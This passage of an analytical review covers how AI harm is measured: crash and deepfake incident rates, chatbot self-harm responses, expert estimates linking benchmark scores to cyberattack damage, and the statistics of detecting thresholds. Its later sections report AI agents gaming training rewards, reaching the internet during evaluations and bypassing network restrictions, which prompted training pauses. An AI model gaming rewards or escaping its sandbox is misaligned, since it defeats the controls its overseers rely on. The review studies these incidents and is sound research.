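Mengesha and colleagues made a better estimate using national data. Companies reported 537 crashes involving automated driving systems to the US road-safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated autonomous mileage rose from 57 million miles to 187 million in the same period.

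| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Autonomous miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

The crash count nearly doubled, but the rate fell by about 42%. The mileage figure is less reliable than the crash count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for 2025 from Waymo's announcements that its cars had passed 100 million and 200 million miles, then scaled up by Waymo's share of the industry, using the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. With 49%, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with 68%, about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the improvement doesn't depend on which share is used.

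Waymo accounts for 49% of the industry's mileage and 68% of its crash reports. These shares are a poor basis for ranking companies by safety because they cover different periods, and because companies that drive mostly on motorways would be expected to have fewer minor collisions than one that drives in city traffic. If the periods matched, the shares would mean that Waymo reports about 2.2 times as many crashes per mile as the other companies combined.

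### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust for exposure in a second study, of 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody has to report how many deepfakes they make, so the study instead used the number of stars that eight open-source deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.

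They used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to represent attention. Their model for the expected number of incidents μ in month t was:

ln μ(t) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + ln(star index)

The last term makes expected incidents proportional to the star index, all else being equal. The team then calculated the excess, which is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents. They searched it for changepoints, dates when the average level of a series shifts. Adding another changepoint can always improve the fit, so the method penalizes each one.

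The main result was a changepoint in March 2022. Over the remaining 43 months of the study, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. Recorded incidents rose from about 0.3 a month before the changepoint to 6.5 a month after it, although most of that rise came in 2023. Abraham and colleagues call the change irreversible. They contrast it with self-driving cars, where a few identifiable companies can stop their fleets after a serious crash.

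Of all the public incident data, this series looks most like a threshold. The contrast between a quiet period and a later, busier one held up in most of the team's checks, but when the step occurs and whether it is permanent depend on the settings used.

| Analysis | Start of the elevated period | Later return towards the average |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 | No |
| Smaller penalty for changepoints | January 2023 | Yes, from February 2025 |
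| Separate check, stars halve in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 | Not given |
| Separate check, stars halve in 24 months | September 2021 | Not given |

The smaller penalty matters most for the claim of permanence because it separates the last eight months from the rest of the 43-month plateau. Incidents in those months reached 13.2 a month, the highest level in the study, but the excess was only 0.05 standard deviations above the mean because the star index had grown so much. The plateau's average may therefore include a return to normal at the end. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfake tools had really become less harmful per use or the star index had simply grown faster than real use.

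GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure because they record interest among GitHub users. A criminal who pays for a deepfake website doesn't need to visit GitHub, and a programmer can star a tool without running it. If real use grew tenfold while the star index grew fivefold, a constant incident rate would appear to double. Stars may also rise when a tool is in the news, so the index would partly measure attention rather than exposure.

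The equation already includes a curve for growth over time, so the excess shows only departures from that curve. A step in the excess means that incidents grew less smoothly than the curve allowed, not that incidents per star jumped in March 2022 and then stayed level.

The team also adjusted the most recent months for late reports, which is called nowcasting. If only a fifth of a month's incidents usually reach the database within a few weeks, the analyst multiplies the early count by five. This works when delays follow a stable pattern. The typical delay was one day for deepfake incidents since 2021, but the average for self-driving cars was 170 days. A project like Atherton's search through Kosovo's news can also add a batch of old cases that analysts could not have predicted from past delays.

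Forecasts based on the same adjusted counts varied widely. Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard forecasting models, which predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month over the following year. The lowest forecast assumes the peak has passed, and the highest extends the recent growth. The Poisson forecast for all AI incidents would probably have varied similarly if its researchers had allowed for a decline.

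### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues assess only whether exposure and harm per exposure rose or fell between two periods, rather than fitting a curve to the whole series. In their framework, an analyst uses direct measurements where they exist, then combinations of indirect data, then expert estimates. If the plausible range still spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer.

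Mengesha and colleagues' main case concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as an incident if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the later entries described whole groups of users. Counting everyone in those groups raised the 2025 total to between about 10,000 and 110,000. In the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general articles, they found one individual case in 2024, counted as one instance of harm, and three in 2025, counted as four. Measured harm therefore rose fourfold or several thousandfold, depending on the database and the counting rule.

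They therefore built an estimate from other data. They first put the number of Americans who use chatbots each week at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to all chatbots to estimate the number of relevant conversations.

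To estimate how many of them went badly, the team used OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about self-harm. The tests suggested that about 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
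| Share with an inadequate response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

On these figures, chatbots became much safer per conversation, but the total number of bad conversations increased. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. They ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 59% probability of "mitigating", 10% of "escalating" and 32% of no clear classification.

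The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests. The team calculated harm by multiplying conversations by the share of inadequate responses, so dividing harm by conversations just gives that share back. An error in the number of users would largely cancel out, but the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which overstates the uncertainty.

In another respect, the estimate may understate it. The tests used difficult conversations, and Williams and colleagues found that failure rates on hard prompts can move in the opposite direction from those in real use. If only 10% of ordinary conversations in 2024 had an inadequate response, the total would be 400,000 instead of 2.4 million. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved when ChatGPT did and by as much. That is doubtful for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and often validate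 what users say.

The framework works less well for deliberate harm. To calculate how often AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms succeed, an analyst would have to know how many attacks criminals attempted, including those that failed unnoticed. In the annual Verizon data breach reports that Mengesha and colleagues examined, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the breached firms were of unknown size, and the reports don't identify which attacks used AI. The team declined to classify this trend or the one in deepfake scams. Incidents of these kinds make up a growing share of the public databases, and they could rise sharply as AI capability increases because they may depend on a long chain of steps all succeeding.

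## Expert estimates that turn capability scores into harm probabilities

When incident data are missing, as they are for most AI-assisted cyberattacks, some researchers build the dose-response curve from expert judgment. They describe an AI system's abilities to a panel of experts, ask how likely a particular harm would be, and repeat the question for higher levels of ability. Nuclear regulators use similar panels to estimate the chances of reactor failures. The answers are opinions rather than measurements, but an analyst can plot them the way a toxicologist plots test results.

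### A pilot with five hacking tasks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried using expert estimates to turn scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, into probabilities of harm. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Cybench suited them because it records how long the fastest human team took on each exercise, which gives a rough scale of difficulty.

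In their scenario, a criminal group attacks a large company. The experts estimated the chance of success at only one step, making and deploying malware. The researchers put this chance at 25% without AI, based on professional forecasters' estimates from another study. They showed the experts five Cybench tasks, from easiest to hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had full access to a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts had 15 minutes per task to answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them.

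Nine experts took part, but two left halfway through and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the three hardest tasks therefore come from five people, who discussed them in two separate groups. The table shows the average of their final estimates.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task solved | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
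|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group B's estimates rose gradually, by at most five percentage points at a time. Group A's rose by 14 points at the 42-minute task, fell at the next, and rose by 19 at the 244-minute task. One member of Group A thought the 123-minute task was more tedious than difficult and the 244-minute task was the first with realistic constraints. Any threshold in the pilot therefore comes from how three people reacted to particular exercises.

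The shape of the curve also depends on the time scale. From the 123-minute task onwards, Group A's estimates rise almost linearly, by about 16 points for every 100 minutes of human time. On a logarithmic time scale, which METR uses to plot its time horizons, the curve gets steeper towards the end.

The groups disagreed about what the exercises show. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that hacking exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while making malware that works in practice is messy. Discussion within the groups pushed them further apart, widening the gap between their averages on the 244-minute task from 18 points to 25.

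Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Some participants said they had felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Repeating the study with different experts for each task would show how much of the increase in estimates came from the order.

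### From one step to expected harm

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios. In cybersecurity, the team's lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations, most of which it dropped as implausible or unimportant.
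2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors for a world without AI, using historical records where they exist.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of AI systems that give indirect evidence about the factors.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
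6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from a distribution fitted to an expert's answers, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to get a range.

The calculation inside the simulation is:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A key risk indicator could be an incident report or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. The team chose benchmarks instead because they are cheap and work for any model, and because incident reports that mention AI are still too scarce.

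Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is:

20 × 10 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $1 million

If AI raises both the number of attempts and the chance of success by half, it becomes:

20 × 15 × 0.075 × $100,000 = $2.25 million

Two increases of 50% raise harm to 2.25 times its original level, and errors in the estimated increases multiply in the same way. If the true increases were only 20% each, harm would rise to 1.44 times its original level, and the experts would have overstated the extra harm almost threefold.

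Multiplication can make smooth progress look like a threshold, as with attacks that need many successful steps. If each of the four factors rises linearly from its present value to double that value at some capability limit, harm is about 5 times its starting value halfway there and 16 times at the limit, so 27% of the increase comes in the first half.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI and its collaborators, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, it compared three levels of capability: no AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve the hardest tasks the researchers had selected. Its indicators of capability were Cybench, where the best system counted had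 solved 55% of tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws, where the best had solved 12.5%.

With the AI of late 2025, expected annual damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with the hypothetical system. Barrett and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities and that defenders don't improve, so the results describe capability without safeguards, not the risk from a deployed model. They call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them without further validation.

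Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors with five levels of capability for each, so answering in full required each expert to make 50 estimates, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the roles of five experts.

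On the one scenario that both Claude and humans estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. If the humans are right, the other eight models may greatly understate the danger.

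The two scenarios in which AI reduced the estimated damage were espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude attributed this to the AI tools of 2025, which it said would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the drop came from the shape of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI estimates. This can lower the average even if the best guess doesn't change.

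The models offer only weak evidence about thresholds. Claude often wrote that AI would become much more useful once it got past a narrow bottleneck. For attacks on large infrastructure, it wrote that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits but that a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. Yet its estimates sometimes fell when the hardest solvable task was harder, even though a system that can solve that task can also solve all the easier ones. The human estimates of total harm rose with every harder task, although Barrett and colleagues suspect that showing the experts all the tasks at once may have encouraged them to answer this way.

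As the tasks got harder, the human experts also disagreed more about quantities, and their estimates of total harm had a longer tail of extreme values. The curve, like METR's time horizons, is therefore least certain near the limit.

### Dependence, rare disasters and saturated benchmarks

For a given benchmark score, the simulation treats most factors as independent, but attackers are likely to make more attempts when attacks usually succeed. If half of the groups in the example above made 5 attempts with a 2.5% chance of success and the other half made 25 attempts with a 12.5% chance, the averages would still be 15 attempts and 7.5%, but expected harm would rise from $2.25 million to $3.25 million.

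Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on SaferAI's models, drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and concluded that the independence assumption is rarely justified. They note that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated. SaferAI's method captures some dependence, because experts estimate each attack step assuming the previous one succeeded, and each run of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert. Its researchers have not added more because experts would also have to estimate the correlations, and bad estimates could do more harm than leaving the correlations out.

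Expert estimates are also weak on rare disasters. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, eleven times that of a typical attack. An expert who pictures a typical attack will miss most of the harm. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once a model can solve every task, because its score can't rise any further even if its ability does. The curve therefore ends at the level of ability where developers would most want an estimate. The team chose benchmarks that no model had come close to completing, but this only postpones the problem. Jackson and colleagues want tests built for specific scenarios, and welcome a shift towards open-ended ones such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. SaferAI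 plans to add such tests to its risk models, along with incident records and transcripts of what AI systems do.

A related proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), relies more heavily on Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI uses a simple network to combine its estimates, while the newer proposal uses one to represent how attackers' and defenders' capabilities jointly determine the risk. A network needs no history of catastrophes, which the proposal presents as an advantage, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 of them, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as when defenders spend more after an attack and make the next one harder.

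### Narrow factors or overall risk

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by asking experts about the total harm directly. Halstead and Righetti did this in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of malicious programs that spread by themselves. The experts' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability had become widely available, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold.

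In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected Americans to report a total of $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in 2025. These forecasts cover far more than one type of attack, so they can't confirm or refute SaferAI's models. They also cover only two levels of AI progress, too few to show the shape of a curve.

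The main argument for asking experts directly for the total is that they can allow for reactions that a fixed formula leaves out. Criminals may rush into a newly profitable kind of attack, and companies may strengthen their defences when losses mount. Critics also doubt that agreement on narrow factors is very useful, because experts who agree on every factor but not on the total must disagree about the formula, and a model built on their agreed answers hides that disagreement.

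SaferAI's researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. Two experts asked a broad question may imagine quite different attacks, so their answers differ even if they agree about the facts. Splitting the total also shows which factor drives the risk, and therefore where a defender should spend money. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a list of steps inevitably leaves out some routes that an expert's overall judgment might have included.

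The researchers say they don't know whether the gain from asking easier questions remains once the answers are multiplied together. They hope to ask experts both kinds of question and compare the answers. For now, the narrow questions seem more useful for locating disagreements, as the pilot did with its two groups. The case for using them to estimate the total is weaker because the formula leaves out how attackers and defenders react.

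### Checking the estimates

Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that a careful reviewer can catch errors in estimates that assume no AI, for which there is some historical evidence. The test provides little evidence about whether reviewers could catch errors in estimates for AI systems that don't exist yet.

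In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated both the pilot and the ransomware study with panels of language models. The panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities and differed most on open-ended counts. Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent gap between humans and models to an ambiguous question, and the answers became consistent after they reworded it.

They also had the panels predict how AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about five percentage points on average, while assuming the average score of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. On one benchmark, the largest error came when an agent outperformed all those the panel had seen. Forecasts near a capability threshold require the same kind of extrapolation. The test also covers only the link between an AI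 system and its score, not the link between the score and real harm.

That second link is hard to check. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a single successful or failed attack is compatible with a wide range of underlying probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for large effects. One of their models predicts that when AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out so many more attacks of a certain type that security companies should notice. But AI models and attacks are changing at the same time, so a rise would be difficult to attribute to a particular level of capability. Jackson and colleagues add that attacks without AI are becoming harder to identify, which will leave analysts without a baseline.

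*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity panels can draw on decades of breach reports, whereas biosecurity panels mostly have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested one part of the chain by randomly assigning 153 novices to attempt biology laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with the internet and the language models of summer 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results.

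| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the experiment found no significant difference. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closer than the virologists, though both groups were small. If the novices were split evenly, only about four or five people in each half completed all the tasks. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but not one as large as the median forecast. It also did not test the more capable models released since.

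Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the experiment with newer models. The median annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie close to a straight line, so the forecasters evidently expected risk to grow steadily with novices' skill, without a jump in that range.

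An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity a similar question. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities. One of these abilities was matching a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

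In these two cases, forecasters expected the high score later than it came and overestimated how much language models would help people in a laboratory. These errors partly cancel out in a forecast of risk for a given year, but not in a curve that maps test scores to harm, because that curve doesn't depend on when a model reaches a score.

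## Whether a threshold curve can be fitted to changing systems

Researchers would have trouble finding a threshold even if they had good incident data instead of expert estimates. A curve is most useful before it bends, but data collected before the bend contain little information about where it will be. AI systems, their users and the methods for counting failures also change while the data accumulate.

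### Locating a bend from early data

Many quantities that rise towards a limit follow an S-shaped curve. The logistic version has a ceiling L, a growth rate k and a midpoint t₀:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Far below the ceiling, it almost matches the exponential L × exp(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives:

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + exp(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

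At 10% of its ceiling, the S-curve therefore lies 10% below the exponential, so it predicts 90 incidents when the exponential predicts 100. A Poisson count with an expected value of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so the curves are only about one standard deviation apart. The table shows how many incidents the exponential must predict for the gap to reach two standard deviations.

| S-curve's position | Gap below the exponential | Incidents needed |
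|---|---|---|
| 1% of ceiling | 1% | 40,000 |
| 5% of ceiling | 5% | 1,600 |
| 10% of ceiling | 10% | 400 |
| 20% of ceiling | 20% | 100 |
| 50% of ceiling | 50% | 16 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that the analyst already knows the exponential, which in practice has to be estimated from the same data. Suppose incidents follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 a year, and the expected counts in five successive years are 6.9, 13.7, 27.0, 52.6 and 100. An exponential that grows by 92% a year matches all five to within one incident. Five years later, the S-curve gives 781 incidents and the exponential gives 2,625.

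A hockey-stick curve is even harder to fit. If every observed dose is below the threshold, the expected counts depend only on the background rate, so any threshold above the highest observed dose fits equally well. The threshold is then unidentifiable, which means its value could not be determined even with unlimited data of this kind.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show that the same can happen with S-curves. They construct a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then slow down. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at first, so even perfect measurements from that period could not distinguish them. A logistic curve avoids this problem in principle because its percentage growth rate falls gradually from the start. But choosing it for that reason produces what the researchers call "spurious certainty",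 since the true process may not be logistic.

Logistic curves fitted to noisy data also tend to place the midpoint, where growth starts to slow, too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted them to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Forecasters of global oil production have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak. A July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the true number was at least ten times higher by the following year. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to AI incidents might similarly conclude too early that growth was about to slow.

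The best time to collect data depends on which parameter is being estimated. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), logistic fits to early and middle data gave a very wide range for the ceiling. But the early data gave tighter estimates of the growth rate and starting size than the same number of points spread over the whole curve. Early AI data could therefore show how fast incidents are growing but almost nothing about the level at which they will stop growing.

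Early data may also come from unusual users. If programmers adopt agents first and hospitals follow, even a precise incident rate for programmers may be of little use in predicting the rate for hospitals.

### Capability, use and time

Even after a curve has bent, a single series of yearly counts can't show whether capability caused the bend. Suppose recorded incidents triple every year while use doubles. All three explanations below would fit those figures perfectly.

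| Explanation | Use | Effect of capability on the rate | Other changes | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability makes each use riskier | × 2 | × 1.5 | None | × 3 |
| People report more incidents | × 2 | None | Reporting × 1.5 | × 3 |
| Safeguards partly offset capability | × 2 | × 2 | Safeguards × 0.75 | × 3 |

A regression runs into the same problem. An analyst might write:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × capability + c × ln(use) + d × time

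If capability rises by m points a year and ln(use) by n, the data determine only the yearly rise in ln(incidents), which is bm + cn + d. Here b is the effect of each capability point, c is the effect of ln(use), and d is the yearly effect of everything else that changed steadily. With a measurement of the growth in use, the analyst can set c to 1, which assumes that doubling use doubles incidents, and subtract n. The data still can't separate the two parts of the remainder, bm + d.

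Real series are never perfectly straight, so their small departures from the trend contain some information about the effect of capability. But if capability and time have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of that effect is about seven times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the analyst would need about 50 times as much data for the same precision.

Comparing several models in the same month is much more informative, because their capabilities differ while the news and the reporting rules are the same. But users choose which model to use, and may save the hardest or riskiest tasks for the strongest one. Assigning tasks to models at random would prevent this.

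### Errors in the capability score

Random error in the capability score flattens a fitted line. If V is the variance of the models' true scores and E is the variance of the measurement errors, then on average:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. The fitted slope is then 80% of the true slope. If the analyst includes only the most capable models, whose true scores might have a standard deviation of 5 points, the fitted slope falls to 50% of the true slope. Concentrating on models near the limit therefore flattens the fitted curve further, even if the tests are no less accurate there.

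The same errors can make a sharp threshold look like a gradual rise. Suppose the incident rate jumps tenfold at a true score of 150, and true scores are spread evenly around that level. About 16% of models that score 145 on the test would have true scores above 150, so the average incident rate at a test score of 145 would be 2.4 times the rate below the threshold. It would be 5.5 times that rate at 150 and 8.6 times at 155.

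Analysts can estimate the size of random error by testing each model several times with different tasks, and then correct for it. Tasks that are too easy for the strongest models can make the fitted curve too steep instead of too flat, and repeated testing doesn't fix this.

### Changes during data collection

All the calculations so far assume a fixed curve. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a harm that happens once a month gives an analyst about three incidents per model. Combining several models gives a larger sample, but the analyst must then assume that they differ only in capability.

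Developers also change training in ways that affect behaviour without a matching change in capability. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable rewards or broken tasks. A model trained before this overhaul could behave quite differently from an equally capable one trained afterwards.

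The tests also change in response to failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. An analyst comparing results from before and after these changes would be comparing different tests as well as different safeguards.

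People adapt too. Attackers abandon tricks that stop working, and users who have lost files may give their agents less access. Williams and colleagues give a rough indication of the effect of changes in use. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations, and 2.44 when based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Some of that difference may come from who took part in WildChat rather than the age of the conversations. The older conversations were still of some use, since forecasts based on them were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more.

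Changes in detection can create a false threshold. OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules required new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rules extended this requirement to every use with tools. Suppose the new monitoring catches 80% of incidents and the older methods catch 10%. Even if every model had the same incident rate, recorded incidents per task would jump eightfold at Sol's level of capability. The data would fit a threshold model, but the jump would come from OpenAI's choice of which models to monitor.

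### Pauses after incidents

An incident can change both exposure and detection within a day. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incidents it found were from April. A graph of incidents by date of discovery would show a surge in July, just as the evaluations that caused them stopped.

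OpenAI reacted to the Hugging Face attack by pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of AI development in response to safety concerns. But OpenAI had also just found that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. An analyst therefore can't say whether the incident or the capability threshold caused the change in safeguards.

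Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause in some of its AI training. The company had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built software to block escape attempts.

OpenAI's new controls failed on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It later resumed training without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own testing agents had found weaknesses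 in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

These precautions were sensible, but they remove the data needed to fit a curve. The most capable models now have little opportunity to reach outside systems during training and testing. If researchers see few such incidents after October, they won't know whether the models have become less likely to attack when they have the chance or merely have fewer chances.

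Pauses also bias estimates of the incident rate. Suppose incidents occur at a constant average of three a month, and a company tightens its safeguards after any month with six or more. The next month would average three incidents even if the new safeguards did nothing, so the count would typically fall by half or more. Speed cameras can look more effective than they are for the same reason.

A company that pauses after its first incident can also overestimate its rate. Suppose each task has a one-in-1,000 chance of an incident, and the company divides one incident by the number of tasks completed so far. The incident sometimes comes very early, which makes the estimate far too high, so over many repetitions the average estimate is nearly seven times the true rate. Adding up all the incidents and dividing by all the tasks avoids most of this bias, but requires companies to publish both numbers.

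### Statistical repairs

Statisticians have several ways to fit a rate that changes over time. The simplest lets the rate λ drift by a random amount ε each month:

ln λ(t) = ln λ(t − 1) + ε(t)

This tracks gradual change without requiring the analyst to know its cause, but the forecasts are imprecise. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% range a year ahead runs from about a quarter of the current rate to four times it. The drift can also absorb the effect of capability, since both may raise the rate slowly over the same period.

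Changepoint methods suit sudden shifts better. If the date of a pause is known, an analyst can estimate how much the rate changed then. A comparison group that the pause did not affect, such as ordinary chat, can help separate the pause's effect from that of other events. But a changepoint only gives a date, so if a company releases a new model and tightens its safeguards in the same week, the method can't divide the shift between them.

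Changepoint methods also depend on data quality. Abraham and colleagues applied the same method to self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and to California's mandatory collision reports. They found three changepoints in the database and five in the mandatory reports, but only two dates matched. The mandatory reports showed a shift in August 2023 that the database did not.

A hidden-state model assumes that a system moves between a few states that nobody observes directly, such as "quiet" and "elevated", each with its own typical number of incidents. It estimates the probability of each state in each month, which is useful when a system alternates between familiar patterns. Abraham and colleagues used six states to match their six phases, because the data were too sparse to choose the number formally. The model also assumes that the chance of moving from one state to another stays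 constant, but new safeguards can change that chance, and a new kind of AI model could create a state with no past examples.

All these methods need realistic assumptions about noise. In both series that Abraham and colleagues modelled, the variance was at least 12 times the mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. Some of the excess variance probably came from real changes in the rate, but if it were all noise, an expected count of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 35. The 10% gap between the S-curve and the exponential would then be less than a third of a standard deviation.

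### Warning signs near a tipping point

Another approach is to look for signs of instability before any failures occur. Some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. A simple model is:

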